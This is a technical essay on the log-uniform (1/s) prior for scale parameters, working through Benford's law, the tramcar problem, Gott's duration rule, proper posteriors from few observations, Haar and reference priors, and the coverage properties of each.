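This distribution is also unchanged by rescaling. If the technicians' s follows Benford's law in milligrams, it also does so in ounces. Benford's law is the only distribution of the digits that stays the same in every unit. Berger and Hill report a stronger theorem, that the digits must follow Benford's law if the probability of one particular leading digit, say 3, is the same in every unit.

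The earlier impossibility proofs do not apply to digits. As Hill explains, any set of values defined by their digits alone includes part of every decade, and multiplying the set by ten leaves it unchanged. Knuth's range from 0 to 1 is not such a set. Ignoring the decade wraps the infinite line of log₁₀ s around a circle of circumference 1. A change of unit then rotates the circle instead of shifting the line, and a flat weighting on a circle has a finite total.

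*A Basic Theory of Benford's Law* (Berger and Hill, 2011) describes a game in which two players each secretly choose a number of at least 1, and player A wins if the product starts with 1, 2 or 3. If A draws a number from the log-uniform distribution between 1 and 10, multiplying it by B's number doesn't change the distribution of its leading digit. The product therefore obeys Benford's law, and A wins with probability log₁₀ 4, about 60.2%, whatever B does.

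The astronomer Simon Newcomb stated the law in 1881, after noticing that the first pages of logarithm tables wore out faster than the last. The physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it 57 years later and supported it with twenty tables of data, on subjects from the areas of rivers to the specific heats of chemical compounds. The mathematician Roger Pinkham tried to derive the law from the idea that nature has no preferred unit, but he assumed that a probability distribution on the positive numbers could be unchanged by rescaling. Knuth pointed out that no such distribution exists. The correct theorem concerns only digits, and it does not explain why a particular data set should have no preferred scale. Berger and Hill hold that no simple argument explains why the law appears in so many kinds of data. For example, a wide spread does not guarantee it, since a uniform distribution never comes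 close to the law however wide it is.

Data that obey Benford's law do not confirm the 1/s prior either. The digits give no information about the weight of each decade, and the prior is improper because it gives every decade equal weight.

### Changing the axioms

The impossibility proofs rest on the standard axioms, so another response is to replace the axioms. Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025) do this in *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*. They want to spread probability evenly over infinitely many possibilities while giving each one a higher probability than an impossibility. This can't be done with real numbers, because no real number added to itself infinitely many times gives 1.

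They therefore turn to the hyperrational numbers, which include infinite numbers and infinitesimals. A positive infinitesimal is smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. In their system, the evidence for a proposition is the number of elementary possibilities in which it is true, and the proposition's probability is that number divided by the total number of possibilities. If the total is an infinite number K, each possibility has the infinitesimal probability 1/K, and the K probabilities add up to 1.

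Applying this to the decades of s would replace the useless probability of zero with an infinitesimal one and preserve the ratios between finite ranges. However, Fiorillo and colleagues have not yet derived the 1/s prior from their axioms. They argue that critics of the prior wrongly take the positive real numbers to be the set of possibilities, but they leave identifying the right set, and showing that a uniform weighting of it produces 1/s, to future work. Their system also requires the number line to be countable, which is an unorthodox view. They attribute uncountable sets to the axiom of choice, but Cantor's proof that the real numbers are uncountable does not need that axiom.

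Even if the derivation succeeds, infinitesimals alone will not give the prior a definite median or mean. Suppose that the decades run from 10^(−N) to 10^N mg, where N is an infinite number. Half of the decades then lie above 1 mg, so the probability that s is above 1 mg is 1/2. If the decades run from 10^(−N) to 10^(2N) mg instead, that probability is 2/3, although all decades are still equally probable and the ratios between finite ranges have not changed. The median moves from 1 mg to an infinite value, and the mean, which is infinite in both cases, still depends on the upper limit. The technicians would need to know something about where the range of possible errors ends to choose between the two versions, and a prior for complete ignorance of scale cannot contain that information.

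## How much data does it take to get a proper posterior?

The technicians don't know where the range of possible errors ends, but they can weigh an object of known weight and see how far the reading misses. Whether this gives them a probability distribution for s depends on the shape of the likelihood. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood divided by s, so it is proper if the integral

∫ likelihood(s) ds/s

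is finite. The 1/s prior gives every decade the same mass, so we can treat this integral as a sum in which each decade counts in proportion to its average likelihood. The decades never end in either direction, so the likelihood has to fall fast enough both ways for the sum to converge.

This condition is easy to meet. If the likelihood falls by 20% from each decade to the next, the contributions form a geometric series with a finite sum. But if the likelihood levels off at a positive value in either direction, every decade beyond that point contributes roughly the same mass, and the posterior is still improper.

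The smallest sufficient data sets differ from problem to problem. With the usual improper prior in each case, they are:

| Unknown | Needed for a proper posterior | Needed for a finite mean |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error s, true weight known | 1 reading | 2 readings |
| Number of trams in a town | 1 tram | 2 trams |
| Rate of events | 1 event | 1 event |
| Proportion of successes | 1 success and 1 failure | 1 success and 1 failure |
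| True weight and typical error together | 2 different readings | 3 readings |

### Test readings on a balance

Suppose that the balance's errors are normal with mean 0 and that n test readings miss by x₁, …, xₙ. Multiplying the n normal densities gives

likelihood ∝ s⁻ⁿ exp(−SS/(2s²)), where SS = x₁² + … + xₙ².

When s is large, the exponential is close to 1 and the likelihood falls like s⁻ⁿ. When s is small, the exponential falls to zero faster than any power of s. A single reading is therefore enough to give a proper posterior, as long as its error isn't exactly zero.

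To find the posterior, let w = SS/s². Because w is a constant times a power of s, a 1/s prior on s is a 1/w prior on w. Multiplying this by the likelihood, written in terms of w, gives a density proportional to

w^(n/2 − 1) e^(−w/2).

Under the posterior, SS/s² has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of the squares of n independent standard normal variables. Posterior probabilities for s can therefore be found from a standard table. If we instead fix s and imagine repeating the test many times, SS/s² has the same distribution, so 95% intervals from the 1/s prior also contain the true s in 95% of repeated tests.

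With one reading, w is the square of a standard normal variable z, and s is distributed like |x|/|z|. If the technicians' first reading is off by 1 mg, the median of s is 1.48 mg and the central 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 31.9 mg, a span of about 1.85 decades. Before the reading, they could not give a probability that s was below 5 mg, but now they can put it at 84%.

The interval extends much further above 1 mg than below it, because a balance often makes errors a tenth of their typical size but practically never makes errors ten times their typical size. There is an 8% chance that s is above 10 mg, but only about a 10⁻²³ chance that it is below 0.1 mg.

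More readings narrow the interval quickly. If the average squared error stays at 1 mg², so that SS = n, the posteriors are:

| Readings | Median of s (mg) | Central 95% interval (mg) | Width (decades) | Mean (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 0.45 to 31.9 | 1.85 | infinite |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 1.08 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 0.62 to 2.45 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.70 to 1.75 | 0.40 | 1.08 |

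The interval's width in decades depends only on the number of readings. Errors ten times as large would multiply both ends by ten and leave that width unchanged.

After one reading the posterior is a proper probability distribution, but it has no finite mean. At large s, the posterior density after n readings falls like s^(−n−1), so the k-th moment, the average of sᵏ, involves the integral of s^(k−n−1) out to infinity. This integral converges only if k is less than n. The mean is the first moment, so it needs at least two readings. The standard deviation also depends on the second moment, so it needs at least three.

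After one reading of 1 mg, each tenfold increase in an upper limit far above 1 mg adds about 1.84 mg to the mean. If we cut the prior off at the balance's limits of 0.1 mg and 1 kilogram, the mean is 11.1 mg, and raising the upper limit to 10 kilograms makes it 12.9 mg. Without the reading, the same change raises the mean from 62 grams to 543 grams. The reading removes most of the mean's dependence on the upper limit and makes the limit's effect on the median too small to matter.

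A flat prior on s needs one more observation than the 1/s prior to give a proper posterior. *Improper Priors* (2016) works through an example with a known mean of zero. After a first observation of 6, the product of prior and likelihood falls only like 1/s at large s, so its integral still diverges, though logarithmically instead of linearly. A second observation, of 42, makes the integral finite. The posterior is then the same one the 1/s prior would give after a single observation of √(6² + 42²), or about 42.4, so it has no finite mean either.

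### The tramcar problem

Jeffreys discussed a puzzle he got from the mathematician Max Newman. A traveller changes trains in a foreign town he has only just heard of, and the first thing he sees is a tramcar numbered 100. If the town numbers its trams consecutively from 1, what can he conclude about how many there are?

Call the number of trams N. If the traveller is equally likely to see any of them, the tram's number divided by N is spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever N is. N therefore acts as a scale parameter, apart from being a whole number, and its usual prior is 1/N. The probability of seeing tram 100 is 1/N if the town has at least 100 trams and zero otherwise. The posterior is

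1/N × 1/N = 1/N², for N of at least 100.

Adding up these weights gives, to a good approximation,

P(N > n₀) = 100/n₀.

The median is thus close to 200. There is a 10% chance of more than about 1,000 trams and a 5% chance of more than about 2,000. The maximum-likelihood estimate of N is 100, the smallest number the town could have. Robert and colleagues note that Bayesians often cite the example because an estimate that can never be too high is hard to defend.

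The mean is infinite, because weighting each N by 1/N² gives the sum 1/100 + 1/101 + 1/102 + …, which grows without limit. Suppose the traveller then sees a second tram, independently of the first, numbered 60. The likelihood becomes proportional to 1/N² and the posterior to 1/N³, still for N of at least 100. The probability of more than n₀ trams is then about (100/n₀)². The median falls to about 141 and the 5% point to about 447, and the mean is finite, at about 200. After k sightings, with m the highest number seen, the probability is about (m/n₀)ᵏ and the mean is about km/(k − 1) for k greater than 1. Moments exist only below order k, as they did for the balance.

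With a flat prior, one tram is not enough to give a proper posterior. The observation sets a lower limit of 100, above which the posterior has the same form as the likelihood, 1/N, so every tenfold range has equal mass. *German Tanks, Traffic Wardens, and the End of the World* (2014) looks at a likelihood of this kind for an unknown total, and notes that the range from 1,000 to 10,000 is about as likely as the range from one million to ten million. The post concludes that a single observation gives some information, but not very much. With a flat prior, even that overstates what the traveller learns, because the total mass is infinite and the traveller can't give a probability to any finite range.

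### Gott's rule for remaining duration

The same mathematics appears in a well-known prediction about time. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, proposed a rule for predicting how long something will last from its present age. If you come across it at a random moment, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of its total duration. In that case, its remaining time is between 1/39 of its age and 39 times its age. Human spaceflight was 32 years old in 1993, so the rule gave it between 10 months and 1,248 more years. In general,

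P(remaining time > Y × age) = 1/(1 + Y).

Gott (2007) pointed out in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that this is the answer to the tramcar problem, with the age in place of the tram's number and the total duration D in place of N. The prior is proportional to 1/D and the density for observing a thing at its present age is 1/D, so the posterior is proportional to 1/D² for all D above that age. The thing has an even chance of lasting at least as long again, and its expected remaining time is infinite.

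The physicist Carlton Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that an early critic, P. Buch, rejected the rule because its prior can't be normalised. That objection is weak because the posterior can be normalised, and Caves makes a much better objection of his own.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the rule ignores the fact that things that last longer are more likely to be in progress when you look. Suppose half of all geysers run for 1 hour and half for 100 hours, and they start at random times. At any moment, 100 times as many of the long ones are running. If you find a geyser that has been running for half an hour, the likelihood favours a short one by 100 to 1, because a long one spends a much smaller fraction of its life near that age. The two factors cancel, so the odds are even again. Learning the age of a running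 geyser therefore only rules out durations shorter than that age.

When the distribution of durations is unknown, the factor D from this selection also cancels the 1/D in the likelihood. If the prior for durations in general is 1/D, the posterior is still 1/D above the present age, so it is improper. In Caves's analysis, no observed age makes this posterior proper, and Gott's rule requires a prior of 1/D².

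Gott replied by moving the tramcar problem to the traveller's home town. More people live in larger towns, so home towns are larger than average, and a town of size n should get extra weight in proportion to n. Gott accepts that this cancels the likelihood when we know how town sizes are distributed. But suppose we know only that the distribution is exponential with an unknown rate λ. For each λ, the density for the size of a home town is λ²n e^(−λn). Averaging this over a 1/λ prior gives

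∫ λ²n e^(−λn) dλ/λ = 1/n,

which is the prior Gott started with, so the extra weight makes no difference.

The calculation is correct, but it applies the 1/λ prior to λ after we have learned that we are dealing with home towns. If we apply it to towns in general and then multiply by n, we get ∫ λn e^(−λn) dλ/λ = 1. That is a flat prior for n, so the posterior after one tram is again improper. The dispute is therefore about whether the observer is ignorant of the durations of all things of a certain kind or of the durations of those found in progress. Caves grants that Gott's rule follows if the 1/D prior describes things in progress, and recommends the rule when nobody can identify a relevant time scale.

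Most things have an identifiable time scale, which Caves illustrated with dogs. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age, and he gave Gott odds of 2 to 1. Each dog had an even chance by Gott's rule, so Gott would have expected to gain $3,000. *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (Physics World, 2000) reported the challenge. Gott declined, and none of the dogs lived to twice its age. Gott objected that the rule holds for a random dog and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition.

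That defence concedes a lot. Gott had also checked the rule on the world leaders in power on a day in 1993, and the 95% interval was correct for 295 of the 312 whose terms had ended or whose cases were otherwise settled. But the interval is correct whenever the chosen day falls in the middle 95% of a leader's term, which happens about 95% of the time however long terms tend to be. The result is good evidence that the day was not special, but it isn't evidence for the 1/D prior and doesn't show that the rule gives the right probability for a leader, or a dog, of known age.

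In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), the philosophers Monton and Kierland defend the rule for cases in which we know nothing about durations. They imagine a visitor to a park of geysers on another planet, where one geyser has been running for ten minutes and another for many years. They think the visitor should expect the older one to keep running for longer, and most people would probably agree. They also show that the rule is consistent over time. If the visitor applies it to the first geyser at ten minutes, then updates on finding it still running at twenty, the result is the same as applying the rule afresh at twenty.

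The second look only removes durations below twenty minutes from the 1/D² posterior, so the expected remaining time stays infinite however often the visitor looks. But seeing a second tram makes the mean of N finite, because it multiplies the likelihood by another 1/N.

### Rates of events

Suppose that a radiation counter clicks r times in an observation time T. If clicks arrive at random at a rate λ, the likelihood is proportional to λʳ e^(−λT). With the 1/λ prior from Jaynes's argument about the two watches, the posterior is proportional to

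λ^(r−1) e^(−λT),

which is a gamma distribution with mean r/T. Haldane derived it in 1932, and Jeffreys reproduced the derivation.

The exponential makes large rates improbable, since they would have produced more clicks, and the factor λʳ does the same for small rates, which would have produced fewer. One click is enough for a proper posterior. With no clicks, nothing makes small rates improbable, so the posterior remains improper. Robert and colleagues say Jeffreys overlooked this case.

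Three clicks in an hour give an expected rate of 3 per hour and a 95% interval from 0.62 to 7.2. We can also use the posterior to predict what comes next. For a known rate, the probability of no click in a further time t is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the posterior gives

P(no click in time t) = (T/(T + t))ʳ.

After three clicks in an hour, the probability of hearing none in the next hour is (1/2)³, or 12.5%. If we assumed that the rate was exactly 3 per hour, it would be 5%. The difference is larger with less data and a longer forecast. After one click in an hour, the probability of hearing none in the next ten hours is 1/11, or about 9%, compared with less than 0.005% if the rate were exactly 1 per hour. Most of that 9% comes from the possibility that the true rate is well below one per hour and the observer was lucky to hear a click at all.

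With r = 1 the formula becomes T/(T + t), which is Gott's 1/(1 + Y) with Y = t/T. After a single click in an hour, there is an even chance that the next hour will be silent, just as something an hour old has an even chance of lasting another hour under Gott's rule.

The rate has a finite posterior mean after a single click because the exponential suppresses large rates so strongly. The average time between clicks, 1/λ, has posterior mean T/(r − 1), which is infinite for r = 1 and half an hour after three clicks in an hour. So one observation can give a usable expected value for the rate but not for its reciprocal.

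### Successes and failures

For an unknown proportion θ, the counterpart of the 1/s prior is Haldane's prior, 1/(θ(1 − θ)). If r of n trials succeed, the posterior is proportional to

θ^(r−1) (1 − θ)^(n−r−1).

The posterior is proper only if there has been at least one success and at least one failure. The success excludes values of θ arbitrarily close to 0, and the failure excludes values arbitrarily close to 1. Even a thousand successes without a failure leave the posterior improper. If the true proportion is 1%, 100 trials have a 37% chance of producing no successes.

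Once both outcomes have occurred, the posterior mean of θ is r/n, the observed frequency. With the flat prior that Bayes and Laplace used, the mean is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Jaynes found this rule "a bit peculiar" and thought that everyone who had studied such trials would expect the observed frequency.

With exactly one success and one failure, both exponents in the posterior are zero, so it is flat. Jaynes concluded that the flat prior of Bayes and Laplace describes someone who has already seen one success and one failure, or who knows for some other reason that both are possible, rather than someone who is completely ignorant. Haldane's prior describes an earlier state, which Jaynes called a "pre-prior", in which we don't yet know that both are possible.

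Jaynes illustrated the distinction with an unlabelled jar of a chemical compound. If one small sample dissolves in water, a chemist concludes at once that the rest will too. Under the flat prior, the probability that the next sample will dissolve is only 2/3 (Laplace's rule), and it is very unlikely that a large number of samples would all dissolve. With Haldane's prior, the weight after one success is 1/(1 − θ), which grows without bound as θ approaches 1. Jaynes thought this concentration near 1 explained the chemist's inference.

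Jeffreys similarly took identical outcomes to mean certainty that the population is all of one type. Robert and colleagues reject this because the posterior doesn't exist yet, and infinite mass near a value is not a probability of 1 at that value. They are right about the mathematics. Jaynes's example is also weaker than it seems, because the chemist is not completely ignorant and knows that samples of a pure compound behave alike.

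Jeffreys found a better way to express that kind of knowledge, though he thought Haldane's prior itself too extreme. As *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) sets out the idea, we give a probability of 1/2 to the general law that θ is exactly 1 and spread the other half evenly between 0 and 1. The law predicts n successes in a row with certainty, while the flat part predicts them with probability 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the law after n successes is

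1/(1 + 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The posterior probability of the law is 2/3 after one sample dissolves and 11/12 after ten. It never reaches 1, and a single failure reduces it to 0. Because this prior is proper, it gives an answer after any number of trials and any outcome, but someone has to decide in advance how probable the law is.

### When the true weight is also unknown

So far the technicians have tested the balance with an object of known weight. If they weigh a stone of unknown weight μ instead, they have to infer both μ and s from the same readings. The usual prior is flat in μ and proportional to 1/s.

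After one reading x, the likelihood is a normal density with standard deviation s. To get the posterior for s alone, we integrate over μ. As a function of μ, this density has a total area of 1 for every value of s, so the integral adds no factor that depends on s. The posterior for s is therefore still 1/s. We cannot tell from a single reading of an unknown weight how much the readings scatter.

The stone's weight is no better determined. Integrating over s instead gives μ a posterior density proportional to

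1/|μ − x|.

This has the same form as the 1/s prior, but for the distance between the reading and the true weight. It has infinite mass both close to x and far from it. When s was known, one reading was enough to give a normal distribution around x, but without s the technicians can't say whether the reading is off by a microgram or a kilogram. Jeffreys commented that the solution "degenerates in the right way". Robert and colleagues take him to mean that one reading contains too little information, and call this a delicate conclusion to draw without a more formal argument.

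Weighing ten different stones once each doesn't help, because every unknown weight integrates out in the same way and the technicians know no more about s than they did at the start. They need repeated readings of at least one stone. If they have repeated readings of several stones, they can combine them to estimate s. Jeffreys did this with seven sets of gravity measurements from East Africa, using a separate unknown value for each place and a common error.

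Two different readings of the same stone are enough to give proper posteriors for both μ and s. With n readings of one stone, the posterior for s has the same chi-squared form as before, but SS is now the sum of squared deviations from the average reading, and there are n − 1 degrees of freedom because one reading is, in effect, used to estimate the stone's weight. The posterior for μ is Student's t distribution, also with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

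Suppose that the readings are 5,000 and 5,002 mg. Then SS is 2, the median of s is 2.1 mg, and its 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 45 mg. The 95% interval for the stone's weight is 5,001 ± 12.7 mg. Neither posterior has a finite mean, and a third reading is needed to supply one. (If the two readings were identical, SS would be zero and the posterior would still be improper, this time because of very small values of s.)

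Jeffreys noticed that the true weight lies between the two readings with probability 1/2, whatever the readings are. The same figure follows without any prior if each reading is equally likely to be too high or too low, because two readings then fall on opposite sides of the true weight half the time. Robert and colleagues report that Jeffreys extended the result to every family of distributions with unknown location and scale whose median is the location. The probability that a third reading will fall between the first two is 1/3, because each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one.

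### One reading and a guess

It may therefore seem surprising that a valid interval for μ exists after a single reading, even if s is completely unknown. Abbott and Rosenblatt published the first such interval in 1962. The trick is to choose some value A before seeing the reading X, for instance the technicians' guess that the stone weighs 5,000 mg. The interval is then

(X + A)/2 ± η|X − A|,

where η is a fixed number. If η is large enough, the interval contains the true weight at least 95% of the time, whatever μ and s are. When s is small compared with the distance from A to μ, the reading lands close to μ and the interval easily covers it. When s is large, the reading usually lands far from A, and the interval is long. It fails mainly when the reading happens to fall very close to the guess although the true weight is not there.

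Gerard (2026), in *Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters*, derives nearly the same interval from a prior. The prior for μ is 1/|μ − A|, which applies the 1/s form to the distance between the true weight and the guess. The method also needs a prior for the ratio ν = |μ − A|/s, which compares that distance with the typical error. Gerard proves that one reading does not change the distribution of ν, so the posterior will be improper unless the prior for ν is proper.

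For normal errors, Gerard sets ν to 1, which assumes that the guess is off by exactly one typical error. This isn't meant as a realistic belief, but among all proper priors for ν, it gives the posterior for μ the heaviest tails, and so the most cautious wide intervals. When X is above A, the 95% interval runs from A − 9.15(X − A) to A + 10.15(X − A). With a guess of 5,000 mg and a reading of 5,002 mg, that is from about 4,982 to 5,020 mg. Over repeated use, the interval's worst-case error rate is within one in a million of the nominal 5%.

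This is consistent with the earlier finding that one reading leaves s as unknown as before, because the interval needs a value of A chosen in advance, and the Bayesian version also needs a definite assumption about ν, which can't be checked from the reading. If A is a poor guess, the interval is still valid, but it will usually be long because X − A will be large.

Gerard also shows that the original interval is a Student's t interval in which the guess counts as an extra reading. This version also works with larger samples, and is narrower on average than the ordinary t interval if the guess is good. Gerard applies it to the speeds of three interstellar objects. The Bayesian intervals with ν fixed don't keep their nominal error rate when there is more than one reading.

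The two real readings of the stone gave an interval of 5,001 ± 12.7 mg. The reading of 5,002 mg and the guess of 5,000 mg give 5,001 ± 19.3 mg, which is about 50% wider. The interval has to be wider because a guess, unlike a second reading, may be far from the true weight.

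## How little does 1/s encode beside other default priors?

In Gerard's one-reading interval, a guess about the stone's weight counts as an extra reading. We can measure any prior's contribution the same way, by the number of readings that would have the same effect on the posterior.

### Counting a prior in observations

Suppose that the technicians make n test readings with an object of known weight and use the prior s^(−a). The 1/s prior has a = 1 and the flat prior on s has a = 0. A flat prior on the variance s² becomes proportional to s when we write it as a density for s, so it has a = −1. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

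posterior ∝ s^(−n−a) exp(−SS/(2s²)),

where SS is again the sum of the squared errors. Let w = SS/s². Then s is proportional to w^(−1/2) and ds to w^(−3/2) dw, so the density of w is proportional to

w^((n+a)/2) × w^(−3/2) e^(−w/2) = w^((n+a−1)/2 − 1) e^(−w/2).

This is a chi-squared distribution with n + a − 1 degrees of freedom. With the 1/s prior, the degrees of freedom equal the number of readings, so the prior counts as zero observations. The flat prior on s counts as minus one observation, the flat prior on s² as minus two, and the prior 1/s² as plus one.

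Each observation in this count is an imaginary reading with an error of exactly zero. Such a reading has a likelihood proportional to 1/s, so combining it with the 1/s prior gives 1/s². The 1/s² prior is therefore the 1/s prior with one perfect reading added, and it makes the balance look more precise than the data alone do. The flat prior on s takes one such reading away from the 1/s prior, which makes the balance look less precise.

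With five readings and SS = 5 mg², the four priors give:

| Prior | Counts as | Median of s (mg) | 95% upper bound (mg) | True coverage, upper bound | True coverage, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat in s² | −2 | 1.45 | 3.77 | 99.7% | 83.3% |
| flat in s | −1 | 1.22 | 2.65 | 98.2% | 90.9% |
| 1/s | 0 | 1.07 | 2.09 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 1/s² | +1 | 0.97 | 1.75 | 89.7% | 97.2% |

*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) gives the same figures, 0 for 1/s and −1 for the flat prior on s. The flat prior's figure is negative, which is why it needed one more reading than 1/s to give a proper posterior.

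Statisticians call the number of observations a prior is worth its effective sample size. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) lists the standard cases. For an unknown proportion θ, a prior proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1) counts as a + b trials. Haldane's prior therefore counts as zero trials and the flat prior as two, which agrees with Jaynes's view that the flat prior describes someone who has seen one success and one failure. For an unknown rate of events λ, the effective sample size is the observation time the prior is worth. Both 1/λ and the 1/√λ of Jeffreys's general rule count as zero time. But 1/√λ also adds half an event to the number observed, so its effective sample size is one half if we count events instead of time.

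The choice of which prior counts as zero observations is also partly a convention. *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (2020) explains that most methods compare a prior with a baseline chosen for its low information, such as a flat prior for a normal mean. If we took the flat prior on s as the baseline, the 1/s prior would count as one observation. The two priors differ by one observation whichever is the baseline, but the claim that 1/s is worth zero observations needs separate support.

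Effective sample size is also defined in other ways. Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability*, also allow negative sizes, but only when a prior conflicts with the data. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) points out that when the unknown is a table of variances and correlations, the degrees of freedom may not give the right effective sample size, because the parameters depend on one another.

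### Coverage

The last two columns of the table provide some of that support. If many laboratories each tested a balance with five readings and reported a 95% upper bound for s, the coverage would be the share of those bounds that lie above s.

The flat priors push the whole posterior upwards, so their upper bounds are cautious, holding more than 95% of the time, but their lower bounds fail too often. The 1/s² prior has the opposite fault. Only 1/s gives 95% coverage for both bounds, for any number of readings and any true s.

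The faults of the other priors shrink as data accumulate. After one reading, the flat prior on s gives no upper bound, and the upper bound from 1/s² holds only 75% of the time. After 50 readings, the bound holds 96.0% of the time for the flat prior and 93.8% for 1/s².

The 1/s prior is exact because SS/s² has the same distribution under the posterior as over repeated tests. Kass and Wasserman report a general theorem behind this, which they trace to the statistician Charles Stein, that posterior probabilities and coverage agree if the prior is the right Haar prior. A Haar prior is one that a group of transformations leaves unchanged. If the transformations only rescale s, the only Haar prior is 1/s, which Jaynes derived from the change of units.

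### The rival prior 1/s²

When the technicians weigh a stone of unknown weight μ, they have to allow for shifts as well as rescalings, which gives two Haar priors. A standardised error z becomes a reading when it is multiplied by s and μ is then added. A further transformation, which multiplies by b and adds c, can be applied after this one or before it.

- If it comes after, the reading is c + b(μ + sz), so μ becomes c + bμ and s becomes bs. Both are stretched by b, so a small region of the (μ, s) plane grows by a factor of b². The density that keeps the region's mass the same is 1/s². This is the left Haar prior.
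- If it comes before, the reading is μ + s(c + bz), so μ becomes μ + sc and s becomes bs. A small region now grows only by a factor of b, and the density that keeps its mass the same is 1/s. This is the right Haar prior.

The first kind of transformation changes the unit and the zero point of the readings. Jaynes used similar transformations, but his shift μ by a fixed amount without also multiplying it by the change of unit, which is why he obtained 1/s. The second kind changes which error distribution we treat as standard. The statistician Cesáreo Villegas argued, in Kass and Wasserman's summary, that this choice is arbitrary and so should not affect the prior.

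Jeffreys's general rule, applied to μ and s together, gives the left Haar prior, 1/s². Jeffreys found this unacceptable because, under the general rule, estimating more weights from the same number of readings doesn't reduce the posterior's degrees of freedom. Suppose the technicians weigh k stones, N readings in all, with a separate unknown weight for each stone and a common s. Integrating over each unknown weight multiplies the likelihood by s, which removes one degree of freedom. With the 1/s prior, N − k degrees of freedom remain. But the general rule gives the prior 1/s^(k+1), whose extra k powers of s restore the k lost degrees of freedom, so the posterior has N. As Kass and Wasserman put it, with 30 readings and a given scatter, we would be no less certain of a weight if we were estimating ten weights than if we were estimating one.

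More data does not always correct this mistake. Suppose the technicians weigh 100 stones twice each and the true value of s is 1 mg. SS, now the sum of squared deviations from each stone's average, will be close to 100 mg². With the 1/s prior, the 95% interval for s runs from 0.88 to 1.16 mg. With the general rule, it runs from 0.64 to 0.78 mg, which excludes the true value. Weighing more stones twice each only narrows the interval around 0.71 mg.

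Jeffreys's remedy was to treat μ and s as independent and apply the rule to each separately. With s fixed, the rule gives a flat prior for μ, and with μ fixed, it gives 1/s for s. This departs from his general rule, as Robert and colleagues note, but the coverage results support it. For two readings of one stone, the 95% upper bound for s again holds exactly 95% of the time under 1/s, but only 75% under 1/s².

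The right Haar prior is also ambiguous, because it can depend on whether we record a quantity or its reciprocal. Kass and Wasserman give an example from the statistician Peter McCullagh that uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If x has a Cauchy distribution with location μ and scale s, then 1/x also has a Cauchy distribution, with a different location and scale. Converting the right Haar prior for the location and scale of 1/x back to μ and s gives 1/(s(μ² + s²)) instead of 1/s. This hardly matters for balance readings, because nobody records their reciprocals.

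### Calibrated predictions

The same test applies to predictions of the next reading. After one test reading that misses by 1 mg, the 1/s prior gives a 95% probability that the next error will be within 12.7 mg, and over repeated use these predictions are right 95% of the time. The 1/s² prior gives the same probability that the error will be within 3.0 mg, but its predictions are right only 80% of the time.

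Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, turn this test into a rule for choosing priors. For each prior, they work out how far the stated probabilities for the next observation differ from the true frequencies, to a first approximation for large samples. They combine the differences at all probability levels into one number, the predictive discrepancy, and choose the prior that makes it smallest. When the location and scale are both unknown, this rule gives 1/s, however one weights the levels. When only one parameter is unknown and all levels have equal weight, it gives the prior from Jeffreys's general rule, which for a scale is also 1/s.

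Statisticians already knew that the right Haar prior makes such predictions exact, so this result is more a check on the new criterion than fresh evidence for 1/s. The shape parameter φ of the gamma distribution is a more informative example, because it is positive but is not a scale. The prior 1/φ has a much larger discrepancy than Jeffreys's general rule, and a power of about −0.6 does better when φ is above 2. This agrees with Jaynes's point that positivity alone does not justify the 1/s form.

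### Priors that leave the most to learn

Reference priors, in Bernardo's sense, approach the question from the other side. If a prior contains little information, the data should have a lot to add. Bernardo proposed in 1979 to choose the prior under which we expect to learn the most. For a prior q, the expected information from data x is

∫∫ q(s) p(x | s) ln[p(s | x)/q(s)] ds dx,

which is the average logarithm of the factor by which the data raise the density at the true value.

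Kass and Wasserman note that maximising this for a fixed amount of data gives an odd prior, with all its probability on a finite set of separate values. Bernardo therefore imagines repeating the experiment k times and lets k grow without limit, so that the data eventually determine s exactly. The total expected information, which measures what was missing at the start, then becomes infinite. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, deal with this by comparing priors within finite limits on s. Whatever those limits are, the reference prior must give at least as much expected information as any rival as k grows.

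For smooth distributions and large k, the expected information is approximately

½ ln(k/(2πe)) + ∫ q(s) ln[√I(s)/q(s)] ds,

where I(s) is the Fisher information. The first term is the same for every prior. The second is largest when q is proportional to √I(s), which for the balance is √2/s. Between any two limits, the reference prior is therefore the log-uniform distribution.

The formula also gives a second measure of a prior's content, in bits. If s lies between 1 and 100 mg, the technicians can expect to learn 0.84 bits less from extensive data under a flat prior on s than under the log-uniform prior, because the flat prior already favours the upper decade by ten to one. If the range covers six decades, the difference is 2.35 bits, and it keeps growing as the range widens.

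Berger and colleagues also give a formula for the reference prior that does not need the Fisher information. We choose any convenient starting prior, imagine data from a true value s, and average the logarithm of the posterior density at s over those data. As the amount of data grows, the exponential of this average becomes proportional to the reference prior. If s is a scale parameter and we start from 1/s, rescaling shows that the posterior density at the true value is 1/s times a quantity whose distribution does not depend on s. The average logarithm is then −ln s plus a constant, so the reference prior is proportional to 1/s. This argument also covers unknowns such as the length of a range from which we draw a number at random, a continuous version of the tramcar problem. Jeffreys's general rule does not apply there because the likelihood jumps to zero.

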